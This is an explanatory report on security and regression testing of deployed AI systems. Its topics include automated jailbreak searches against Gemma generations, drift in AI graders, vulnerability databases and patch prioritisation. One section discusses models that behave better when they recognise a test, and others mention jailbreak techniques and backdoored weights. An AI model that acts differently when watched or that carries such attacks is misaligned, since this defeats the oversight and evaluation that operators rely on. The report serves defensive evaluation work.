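Studies of real releases have found that a newer model isn't always safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. A program started with 400 harmful requests, repeatedly altered them, such as by adding a role-play or encoding the text, and kept the versions that worked best against each model. An attack counted as successful if an AI judge found that the model had not refused and that its answer was harmful. Mitra repeated the search three times per model from different random starting points.

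| Model | Attack success (± standard deviation) | Cybercrime | Misinformation | Success of the unaltered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 70.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 47.2% | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 83.3% | 79.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 1.9% | 52.8% | 4.6% |

All three Gemma 3 searches had a higher success rate than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but this is weak statistical evidence. When two models are compared with three searches each, the six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of those separate the groups completely, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10. The unaltered requests also worked best on Gemma 3, which makes a real decline in safety more likely. The cause is unclear because the models differ in size and Gemma 3 was the first that could read images. Gemma 4 was the safest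 overall, but it was far easier to use for misinformation than Gemma 2.

The study also found that attacks the program had developed against one generation rarely worked on another, succeeding only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. On Gemma 3, attacks from other generations succeeded at most 6.7% of the time. An operator who saved the attacks that beat Gemma 2 and replayed them on Gemma 3 would have concluded that the upgrade was much safer, even though a new search found more weaknesses than before. A fixed regression set can show that old holes are closed, but finding new ones requires running a new search against each version.

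Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared eight models that accept text and images, two from each of four developers. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to produce harmful answers, and people gave the answers 82,256 ratings. These prompts succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The paper reports small improvements for the Pixtral and Qwen models.

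The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an overall rise of 10% for Claude, but its separate rates go from below 3% to about 19%. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which partly explains the rise. A model that refuses everything scores as perfectly harmless, so an operator should also count refusals of legitimate requests to avoid mistaking an update that makes the assistant useless for a safety improvement.

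### Predicting which answers get worse

If the shop could predict which requests a new version will get wrong, it could send only those to the old version. Sheng and Lu used six benchmarks to test this idea on five updates of open-weight models and on the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. They looked for signals of a negative flip that a program can calculate while the model is running, including the new model's confidence in its answer and measures of how differently the two versions rated the same text.

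The confidence signal worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between the versions added information more often on harder mathematics and code. Even within one type of task, the best signal varied from update to update, and combining several signals rarely beat using the best one alone.

The good results for confidence also depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, which an operator doesn't know. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.85 for those questions alone, but 0.59 to 0.63 for all questions, not far above guessing. Low confidence probably also marks questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old model doesn't help.

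Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Of the three examples they discuss, only one had a clear net benefit, a gain of 1.8 points on a coding test, or three more problems solved out of 164. Going back to the old version fixes some answers but loses the new version's improvements to others. The method also requires running both models and reading their internal probabilities, so the shop could try it on its open-weight model but not on most hosted ones. For now, the shop has to test a new version to find out what it breaks.

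### When the grader changes

Most operators can't pay people to grade thousands of answers, so they use another model, which can also change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of AI graders on student essays. All five version changes made the grader measurably harsher or more lenient, and the direction varied even within one family of models. If the shop's grader became more lenient in June, its assistant could get worse and still get the same score as in March.

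The shop should pin the grader like any other component. If the provider retires the grader, the shop can have the new one grade both the stored March answers and the latest ones, instead of comparing grades from two different graders. This is another reason to keep the full text of every answer.

When the same grader marks both versions, some of its errors cancel out, but not all. Kaplan argues more broadly that the errors cancel out, but the grader of medical advice in his study detected only 77% of the answers known to be harmful. With such a grader, a rise from 1% to 3% would look like a rise from 0.77% to 2.31%, and the shop would need about 1,000 prompts per version instead of 765. A type of harm that the grader never detects would be missed at any sample size.

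Graders can also disagree often. When Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the original judge had called harmful, the larger model agreed on 34 (74%). For copyright, it agreed on only 5 of 10. Before relying on a small difference, the shop should have a person grade a sample from both versions, including answers that the AI grader passed.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. If a new version detects tests more often than the old one, it could score higher on the regression set but behave worse with customers.

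Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. The unmodified Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned being tested in 11% to 15% of their written reasoning. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests didn't drift less than answers to the others, so recognizing the test probably had little effect on his results. But nobody had trained those models to hide anything, so the finding is weak evidence about a model that conceals its behavior on purpose.

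The shop has an advantage over most researchers because it has real customer conversations. It can replace the personal details in recent ones with realistic substitutes, then replay them through the same system prompt and tools that customers use. Replacing some of the test conversations each month keeps the test close to what customers currently ask. The shop can compare results on the remaining conversations with those from March, but for the new ones it should collect answers from both versions while the old version is still available.

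## Following newly disclosed vulnerabilities

The shop depends on other people to find and publish flaws in components that haven't changed. It also depends on a scanner, a program that compares published vulnerabilities with the shop's bill of materials.

### From report to alert

CVE-2026-42208, the LiteLLM flaw that let outsiders read the gateway's database, shows the usual route:

1. Whoever finds a flaw normally tells the maintainers in private, so they can write a fix before attackers hear of it. LiteLLM 1.83.7 contains the fix for this one.
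2. On 20 April 2026 the maintainers published an advisory, a notice describing the flaw and the affected versions, on the project's own page.
3. On 24 April GitHub added the advisory to its global database.
4. On 8 May the CVE record appeared. Only a CVE numbering authority can issue these records. There were more than 460 such organizations in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025).
5. The NVD copies new CVE records within about an hour, as Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. Its analysts may then add a severity score and a list of affected products, which NIST calls enrichment.
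6. On its next run, the shop's scanner downloads the new data, finds the gateway on the shop's list and sends an alert.

A numbering authority can reserve a CVE number before it publishes the record, and the NVD leaves reserved numbers out of its data. If release notes mention a CVE number and the NVD has no entry for it, the flaw may still be real.

### How a scanner finds a match

For an open-source package, the scanner compares three things:

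| | Vulnerability record | Shop's bill of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Where the package comes from | PyPI | PyPI |
| Package name | `litellm` | `litellm` |
| Version | From 1.81.16 up to but not including 1.83.7 | 1.81.16 |

The scanner has to compare versions number by number. A release numbered 1.83.10 would come after 1.83.7 and include the fix, but a program that compares versions alphabetically would place it before 1.83.7 and wrongly report it as vulnerable. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing ranges by using PyPI's release history to turn each range from OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, into a list of actual versions.

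The NVD instead identifies products by CPE, a naming scheme for hardware, operating systems and applications (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A CPE name includes a vendor as well as a product, but a list of Python packages usually has no vendor names. The scanner's match between `litellm` on PyPI and a CPE vendor and product is therefore a guess.

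### Where matching fails

When a match fails, the scanner reports nothing, just as it does for a safe component. A match may fail because the bill of materials is missing information. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 50 open-source bills of materials in which two-fifths lacked package versions. Without the version, a scanner can't determine whether a component falls within the affected range.

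Package names can also be hard to match to advisories. Python code can import a package under a different name from the one on PyPI. For example, `PIL` comes from `pillow`, and `sklearn` from `scikit-learn`. Wang and colleagues used a public list of 1,157 such pairs, but some names still didn't match. A list of packages built from import statements will therefore miss some flaws, but the package manager's records contain the right names. Renaming a project on PyPI creates a similar problem because old advisories may mention only the old name.

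Bundled copies are harder to find. If the order-lookup tool contained its own copy of Starlette, the bill of materials would probably list the tool but not Starlette. Some scanners look for known files by their hashes, but a file no longer matches if the tool's developers changed even one line of it.

Scanners can also miss dependencies that nobody listed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined 52 open-source language-model projects and found dependency files in only 30 or 33 of them (the paper gives both figures). A scanner that reads only those files has nothing to check in the other projects. Scanning the finished container image avoids this problem.

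The opposite error is an alert about code that the program never runs. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the finished product. The share was 59% in their own test data, so the shop shouldn't assume that nearly every alert is harmless. A tool can trace which functions a program calls, but tracing is unreliable in Python, where a program can choose a function by name while it runs.

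The shop can test its scanner by adding LiteLLM 1.81.16 to a trial bill of materials and checking that an alert arrives. It can then do the same with a container that holds a bundled copy of a package with a known flaw. If the second test produces no alert, the shop has to ask its suppliers about bundled code.

### The NVD's change of 15 April 2026

Until April 2026 the NVD's aim was to enrich every CVE. In a statement of 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only those meeting certain criteria. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists three groups:

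- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog of exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems, web browsers, container environments, and programs that manage identities and passwords

The NVD still lists every other CVE, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one. It now reanalyzes a changed CVE only if it knows the change materially affects the data NIST added. Users can email NIST to request any of this work, but NIST promises to do it only as resources allow.

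NIST's reason is a 263% increase in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. That figure seems too high. About 18,300 CVEs were published in 2020 and 48,171 in 2025, an increase of about 163%, so NIST may have given the 2025 total as a percentage of the 2020 total. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew.

Rising submissions were only one cause of the backlog. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST's management was not enough to clear the backlog or keep pace with submissions. According to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, NIST had two years' notice that it needed a new contractor but left the program short of staff until late November 2024. The backlog was around 13,000 vulnerabilities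 when NIST promised to clear it and exceeded 27,000 by the end of 2025.

In April, NIST moved every backlogged CVE that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". None of them was in the KEV catalog, because NIST had always prioritized the flaws listed there. A scanner that needs the NVD's product names may never find a match for the CVEs that were moved.

Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted what happened to the CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June:

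| | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published, excluding rejected records | 13,441 | 100% |
| NIST selected for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| NIST had analyzed | 6,759 | 50% |
| NIST had added product names | 6,755 | 50% |
| NIST had added its own severity score | 2,645 | 20% |

A scanner that relied only on the NVD's product names therefore could not have matched about half of the new CVEs. Bos wrote for a company that sells a replacement for NIST's enrichment and so has an interest in showing a large gap. Some of the 1,583 CVEs that NIST had selected but not analyzed were also only days old. The 5,099 "Not Scheduled" CVEs are the more serious problem because they had no date for enrichment.

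NIST may be analyzing the selected CVEs faster. The median time to analysis fell from 3 days 17 hours in March to 1 day 22 hours in June, but Bos points out that these figures leave out CVEs still awaiting analysis. NIST aims to analyze flaws in the KEV catalog within one day, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*.

AI software doesn't clearly fit the NVD's new criteria. The list of critical software doesn't include model gateways or serving engines, although LiteLLM or vLLM would qualify if federal agencies use them. CVE-2026-42208 qualified on 8 May because attackers were already exploiting it. The NVD might not add a product name to the record of an equally serious flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

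### The position in late 2026

The number of CVEs has kept rising since April. More than 67,000 had come out by 18 September, and one forecast put the year's total at 96,000, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. The total passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the average rate roughly doubled in the autumn:

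$$\frac{67{,}000}{261\text{ days}}\approx 257\text{ per day} \qquad\qquad \frac{100{,}000-67{,}000}{61\text{ days}}\approx 541\text{ per day}$$

Even if NIST matched its record output of 2025, it could enrich only about 42% of 100,000 CVEs.

Some of the new records describe flaws that don't exist. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They still reached the NVD, and one had the highest possible severity score. If an operator lets a coding agent respond to every CVE automatically, the agent could change working software to fix an imaginary flaw.

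Two US agencies are working on reforms. In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernizing the NVD, including how to use AI and automation, and accepted answers until 13 October. On 22 September CISA published a framework for improving CVE data. It proposes metrics such as the share of records that meet quality criteria, but sets no targets or deadlines. Neither document restores enrichment for the CVEs that NIST has set aside, so the shop should plan to get its package data elsewhere.

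### Other sources of vulnerability data

| Source | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Project's own advisory page | The earliest notice, often with workarounds and the conditions under which the flaw matters | The shop has to follow each project separately |
| GitHub's global advisory database | Advisories from many projects in one format, with package names and version ranges | It listed the LiteLLM flaw nearly four days after the project did |
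| OSV | Records from GitHub and other databases, with the versions that introduced and fixed each flaw | It covers open-source software, so hosted models are missing |
| CVE records | One identifier that links the other sources | Quality varies among the numbering authorities |
| NVD | Product names and some severity scores | It had added product names to only half of the CVEs in Bos's sample |
| KEV catalog | Confirmation that attackers have used the flaw | It can't warn anyone before the first attack |

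CISA also adds details to some CVE records through a program called Vulnrichment, and plans to let more organizations do the same.

The scanner should use OSV or GitHub's database as its main source for the assistant's packages, because both use the package names in the shop's bill of materials. The shop should also subscribe directly to the advisory pages for LiteLLM and vLLM, since a flaw in either package could expose the whole assistant. The NVD remains useful for products that don't come from a package site, such as network equipment.

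In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) names slow updates, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common problems with vulnerability databases. Using several sources reduces delays and gaps but produces more conflicts. The same flaw can have a GitHub identifier, an OSV identifier and a CVE number, so the scanner should use the cross-references in each record to merge the duplicate records into one alert. If two sources list different ranges of affected versions, the shop can treat every version in either range as vulnerable until someone has read the project's advisory.

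### Flaws in the dependencies of language-model projects

Liu and colleagues measured how long flaws in AI software stay hidden. They extracted the names of 482 packages from the code of their 52 projects, then found 890 known flaws in those packages using the commercial database Snyk. For each flaw, they measured the time from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure. The median was 56.2 months. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months.

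TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws (71%), and only TensorFlow is AI software, so the longer median doesn't necessarily mean that AI packages get less scrutiny. Advisories often list every version before the fix as affected, without establishing when the flaw first appeared, which makes it look older than it is. Even if the true median is half as long, the components the shop approved in March probably contain flaws that nobody will publish for years.

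Most of the known flaws did get fixed:

| When the package's maintainers released a fix | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 68.9% |
| After disclosure, with a median delay of 25 days | 28.0% |
| Never | 3.1% |

The 3.1% is about 28 flaws, which tended to be in less popular packages. Upgrading can't remove these flaws, so an operator has to replace the package, block access to the vulnerable function or write a fix.

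Of the 33 projects whose dependency files the researchers checked, 25 (76%) allowed at least one version with a known flaw. So did 19.8% of the dependencies pinned to an exact version and 28.5% of those specified as a range. This comparison makes ranges look riskier than they are, because the researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it included any flawed version, although an installer would normally choose the newest version in the range. A pinned dependency stays on a flawed version until someone changes the pin. StarCoder, a model for writing code, had pinned `transformers` 4.28.1 and `tqdm` 4.65.0, both of which had known flaws. The researchers didn't check whether any project ran the vulnerable code.

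Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted code changes that dealt with vulnerabilities. Of these 100 changes, 79 updated a dependency. Half of those updates came within 11 days of the fixed release, and the slowest took 502 days. These figures exclude projects that never updated, so 11 days understates how long a typical project takes to react.

### Package versions that language models choose

Developers increasingly let a language model choose their dependencies. In their May 2026 study, Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and looked up each package version in OSV's data. They asked for the versions in two ways:

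| | As a comment beside each import | In a separate dependency file |
|---|---|---|
| Package uses for which the model gave a version | 26.8%–95.2% | 6.5%–59.2% |
| Tasks with at least one version that had a known flaw | 36.7%–55.7% | 21.8%–44.3% |

In the first format, between 63% and 75% of the flawed versions, depending on the model, had a flaw rated high or critical in severity.

These figures overstate how often the models themselves specified a flawed version in everyday work. The researchers included only packages that have had at least one known flaw. When a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaw in that. The most common flawed version was Django 6.0.1, with 400 cases across all ten models. It came out in January 2026, after most of the models' training data ended, so the researchers probably filled in the version in most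 of those cases.

Other results show that models prefer old versions. When models specified a version of `requests`, a popular package for web requests, they chose 2.31.0 in 75% of cases. Models typically chose versions released 9 to 31 months before their training data ended. Between 72% and 91% of the flaws in the chosen versions were already public when the training data ended, so lack of information doesn't explain most of the bad choices. A version that was popular for years appears in far more training text than the release that fixed its flaws.

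Models also specified versions that PyPI didn't offer for 2,998 (11%) of the 26,691 package uses in the comment format. In 241 of those, the package name was wrong.

Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source substantially reduced the number of flaws. If the shop uses a coding assistant, it should therefore run the scanner on every dependency file the assistant writes before installing anything.

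### Statements that a product is not affected

VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a machine-readable way for a supplier to state whether a known vulnerability affects its product. The possible answers are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". Suppose the order-lookup tool includes a flawed version of Starlette but never uses the vulnerable part. Its developers could publish this statement:

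| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The CVE number of the Starlette flaw |
| Product | Order-lookup tool 2.3.0 |
| Status | Not affected |
| Reason | The program never runs the vulnerable code |

The shop's scanner can then close the alert without anyone investigating. But the shop has to trust the developers' analysis, and the statement covers only version 2.3.0. Whether the shop is affected may also depend on how it uses the tool. According to LiteLLM, the Starlette bypass affects only deployments that meet three conditions, so no single yes or no is right for every customer.

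Radanliev and colleagues propose generating VEX statements automatically for AI agents, using evidence from the running system. Their program starts with a bill of materials that includes models, prompts and tools. It then records what the agent does, such as which libraries it loads, which tools it calls, and whether it connects to outside addresses. It marks a vulnerability as "affected" only if a component matches a CVE and the records show every condition needed for an attack, and as "not affected" otherwise. It signs the statement and a description of the environment so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

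The researchers tested this on about 10,000 component entries, 62% from real software and the rest synthetic. They report an F1 score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no missed vulnerabilities and no false alarms. Matching the bill of materials against CVEs, without evidence from the running system, scored 0.78. No independent set of correct answers existed, so the researchers used their own rules to produce one. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a trained classifier reproduced those rules, and are weak evidence of whether an attacker could have exploited the flaws.

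Missing evidence is a bigger problem, because the rules tended to return "not affected" when the researchers deleted some of the records. That default is risky for a security team, although the paper calls it conservative. For example, if the gateway has an administrative page that the shop opens once a month, a week of records might show no use of the page even though an attacker could reach it. The shop could use such a system to decide which alerts to examine first, but should change the default to "under investigation".

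VEX also requires an identifier. It can't describe a flaw that nobody has numbered, which excludes most flaws in models themselves.

### Flaws in models that have no CVE

The CVE system does cover the software around a model. For example, CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in how PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, loads model files. In versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code on the computer that opened it, even through a loading method that developers had thought safe. The record lists the package and the affected versions, so a scanner can find vulnerable installations. But it doesn't identify the malicious files that exploit the flaw, and an operator who has updated PyTorch could still be running a model that someone has tampered with in another way.

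A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, is much harder to describe in a CVE record. It works only some of the time, and may work on models from several companies. If an update reduces its success rate from 30% to 5%, it isn't clear whether the flaw is fixed. The provider of a hosted model can also block a jailbreak with a filter without changing the model's name, so the scanner has no version number to compare.

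Poisoned weights, which an attacker has altered through training data or by editing the file, may have no fixed version, because the publisher may be the attacker. The remedy is to stop using the model. A list of hashes could identify exact copies, but compressing a model or training it further changes its hashes and may leave a backdoor in place. To find these modified versions, the shop would need to know which model each one came from, but Hugging Face pages often omit this.

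Several public registries cover parts of this gap. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, gives its own identifiers to failures of particular models. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems, and ATLAS, from the nonprofit MITRE, catalogs techniques for attacking AI systems. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published a note in April 2025 on jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. Some providers also pay people who report jailbreaks privately. Security engineers can learn from these sources, but the sources don't routinely list the affected and fixed versions that a scanner needs.

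Many problems appear only in developers' discussions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to find posts about security on Hugging Face and GitHub, and it selected 312,868 of about 2.2 million posts. The number of such posts grew much faster than the number of CVEs. The researchers count accidents as well as attacks as security issues, so many of the posts would never have qualified for a CVE. They also read a sample of 753 posts and found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, and had one less often than problems with software.

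Searching for words like "vulnerability" isn't enough to find these posts. Only about 1% of the discussions contained the researchers' security keywords, while the classifier flagged 14%. When attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into the Ultralytics image-recognition package, developers first reported a "PyPI discrepancy". The shop should therefore read all new discussions on the pages for its open-weight model and the model's known ancestors, which is feasible for one or two models.

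For these flaws, the shop has to do the matching itself. When someone publishes a jailbreak, the shop can run it on both of its models enough times to estimate a success rate, then add it to the regression set. If someone reports a backdoor and describes the trigger, the shop can test that trigger too, although a model that passes may respond to a different one. If the report names the exact files the shop is using, the shop should take the model out of service before investigating.

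## Deciding how fast to install a new version

The shop stayed on LiteLLM 1.81.16, so it avoided the malicious releases of March 2026 but kept the flaw that LiteLLM disclosed on 20 April (CVE-2026-42208). An operator who always installed the newest version would have received the fix promptly but might also have installed the March malware. The shop has to decide for each new release whether to install it immediately or wait before installing it.

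### How soon attackers used new flaws

Sysdig runs honeypots, which are decoy servers with deliberately vulnerable software, and watches who attacks them. In spring 2026 it reported early attacks on the open-source AI programs LiteLLM, Langflow (a tool for building agents) and Marimo (a notebook for writing and running Python code).

| Program | Public advisory (UTC) | First attempt Sysdig saw | Delay |
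|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 17 March | 18 March | Within 20 hours |
| Marimo | 8 April, 21:50 | 9 April, 07:31 | 9 hours 41 minutes |
| LiteLLM | 20 April, 21:14 | 26 April, 04:24 | 5 days 7 hours |

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) is the original report on Langflow. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) adds that the first theft of data came just before the 25-hour mark. Marimo's attacker was quicker, copying a file of credentials 13 minutes after the first attempt, according to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026). Nobody had published attack code, so the attacker must have worked from the advisory. The flaw had no CVE number yet, so a scanner that relies on CVE records would have missed it. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 23 April, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), two weeks after the attack.

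Marimo was attacked even though it is less popular than Langflow, with about 20,000 GitHub stars against 145,000. But a security vendor chose these three flaws to write about, and vendors don't write posts like these about flaws that nobody attacks. In the first 12 hours, 126 internet addresses contacted the Marimo decoys, and only one went beyond scanning. The actual delays could also be shorter than those recorded, since a decoy records only the attacks that reach it.

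### Why published times to exploitation disagree

Time to exploitation is the time between a flaw becoming public and attackers using it. Published figures range from more than two years to less than zero:

| Who measured it | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, a security company | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 and about −7 days in 2025 |
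| Zero Day Clock, a project covering over 83,000 CVEs | Disclosure | Exploitation | Median of 771 days in 2018, and hours in recent years |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | KEV listing | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | First public attack code | Median of 1 to 2 days in 2020–2025, and 5 days in 2026 |

The Mandiant figures come from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research that also includes original measurements from public records. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock.

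Much of the disagreement comes from using different start and end points. The first attack on the LiteLLM flaw came 5 days 7 hours after the project's advisory and 36 hours after GitHub's global database listed the flaw, but 12 days before the CVE record. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on the day the CVE record appeared, so its time to exploitation is zero by the method of Lbath and colleagues.

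Means and medians also behave differently. Suppose attackers used one flaw 90 days before its patch and four others 1, 2, 5 and 40 days after. The median is 2 days, but the mean is negative:

$$\frac{-90+1+2+5+40}{5}=-8.4\text{ days}$$

A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can therefore make the mean negative, even if attackers start exploiting most flaws only after the patch is released.

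All of these figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited, so the shop can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is. They can also make exploitation in recent years look faster than it was, because a slow attack on a 2018 flaw has had eight years to be counted and one on a 2026 flaw has had only a few months. Lbath and colleagues avoid this second problem by counting only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, so that flaws from every year are tracked for the same length of time.

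With that correction, Lbath and colleagues found no speedup. Each year, 24% to 30% of the listed flaws were in the catalog on or before the day of their CVE record. The lack of a speedup is hard to reconcile with demonstrations in which AI models wrote working browser attacks from public patches within hours. They suggest that defenders may be absorbing more and worse flaws at an unchanged pace, or that attackers may not yet be using these models at scale, or may be using them in ways that the catalogs don't capture. The records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

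The differences between flaws matter more to the shop than the trend. Attackers go after some flaws in AI software within a day, but most of the thousands of flaws published each month will never cause the shop problems, so it needs a way to tell which ones are urgent.

### Ranking by severity, forecast and known attacks

The usual severity score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, with 7.0 and above rated High and 9.0 and above Critical. It measures how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not whether anyone is attempting it. Selecting only High and Critical vulnerabilities also no longer shortens the list much. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of CVEs with those ratings rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. October had 16,949 records, so at that share about 300 a day would be High or Critical.

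EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. The nonprofit FIRST recalculates the scores daily with a model trained on past attacks. A flaw with a severity of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.2% can often wait behind one with a severity of 7.5 and a score of 40%. Low scores still add up. If the shop has 20 unpatched flaws at 2% each, and they are independent, the chance that attackers will try at least one of them somewhere within a month is:

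$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$$

EPSS covers exploitation attempts anywhere in the world, so it doesn't account for whether attackers can reach the shop's copy. It also scores only flaws that have a CVE number, which the Marimo flaw lacked when the attack began.

The KEV catalog gives the strongest evidence of the three, but it comes late. The LiteLLM flaw entered the catalog 12 days after the first attack Sysdig saw. A listing is a good reason to fix a flaw first, but attackers may already be using flaws that aren't listed, so a missing entry is a poor reason to delay.

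### CISA's directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that combines known attacks with three other criteria. It binds US federal civilian agencies, not companies like the shop. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that contractors must follow it only if their contracts require it. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December. CISA encourages everyone else to adopt the method, which is free to use.

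The agency answers four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines them:

- **Known exploitation:** is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- **Exposure:** can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
- **Automation:** can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in?
- **Impact:** does an attack give total control of the software, or disclose everything on the system? If not, the impact is partial.

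The answers lead to a deadline:

| Exposed | Automatable | Impact | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
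| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. A forensic check means looking for signs that someone has already broken in. CISA advises collecting the data held in memory before patching, because it disappears when the computer loses power, and finishing a written report within 72 hours of the KEV listing.

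The deadlines change when the answers do. If the agency takes a server off the internet, the deadline usually gets longer, and if CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog, it gets shorter. For every CVE, CISA publishes its answers to all the questions except the one about exposure, which only the operator can judge.

The previous directive generally gave agencies 14 days for every flaw in the KEV catalog, or six months for older ones. The new one puts few flaws in the fastest group. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that when CISA tried the method at one large agency, only 1% of the vulnerabilities found on its systems had a three-day deadline, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. (Tenable's own summary requires a forensic check for every KEV flaw with total impact. CERT/CC's table gives 14 days and no check if the system is unexposed and the attack can't be automated.)

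### Two flaws in the example system

Suppose strangers can reach the shop's gateway from the internet. Suppose also that the server running its open-weight model has PyTorch 2.5.1, where a malicious model file can run code when someone loads it (CVE-2025-32434). The shop might answer the four questions like this:

| | Gateway flaw | PyTorch flaw |
|---|---|---|
| In KEV | From 8 May 2026 | No |
| Exposed | Yes | No |
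| Automatable | Yes, an attacker needs no key | No, someone has to load the attacker's file |
| Impact | Total | Total |
| Deadline | 3 days, with a forensic check once it is in KEV | Next upgrade |

The directive came out after the gateway flaw, but its three-day deadline, counted from LiteLLM's advisory, would have given the shop until 23 April, more than two days before the first attack Sysdig saw. That deadline depends on the last answer, whether the impact is total or partial, which is debatable. The shop could call the impact total because the gateway's database holds the keys to its model accounts, or partial because an attacker can read the database but doesn't control the server. If the shop had answered "partial", the deadline would have been 14 days, or 4 May, more than a week after the attack. The shop couldn't have looked up CISA's answer in time, because the CVE record didn't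 appear until 8 May.

If the gateway had accepted connections only from the shop's own web server, the deadline that applied before the KEV listing would have been 60 days. The shop can remove this exposure at a convenient time, before anyone finds a flaw.

The PyTorch result lets a flaw that gives total control wait for months, which is reasonable if the shop loads only model files it has approved and checks their hashes. If its engineers try out unfamiliar models on the same server every week, the next upgrade is too late. The four questions don't cover how people use the software or how valuable the data on the machine is, so the shop should shorten a deadline when either increases the risk.

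A three-day deadline can also be too slow. The Marimo flaw would have had that deadline on an exposed server, but the attack came 62 hours before it ran out. For flaws like this, the shop has to cut off access first and patch afterwards.

### The two attacks on LiteLLM

Updating within hours is only safe if the new release is genuine, and twice in 2026 LiteLLM's wasn't.

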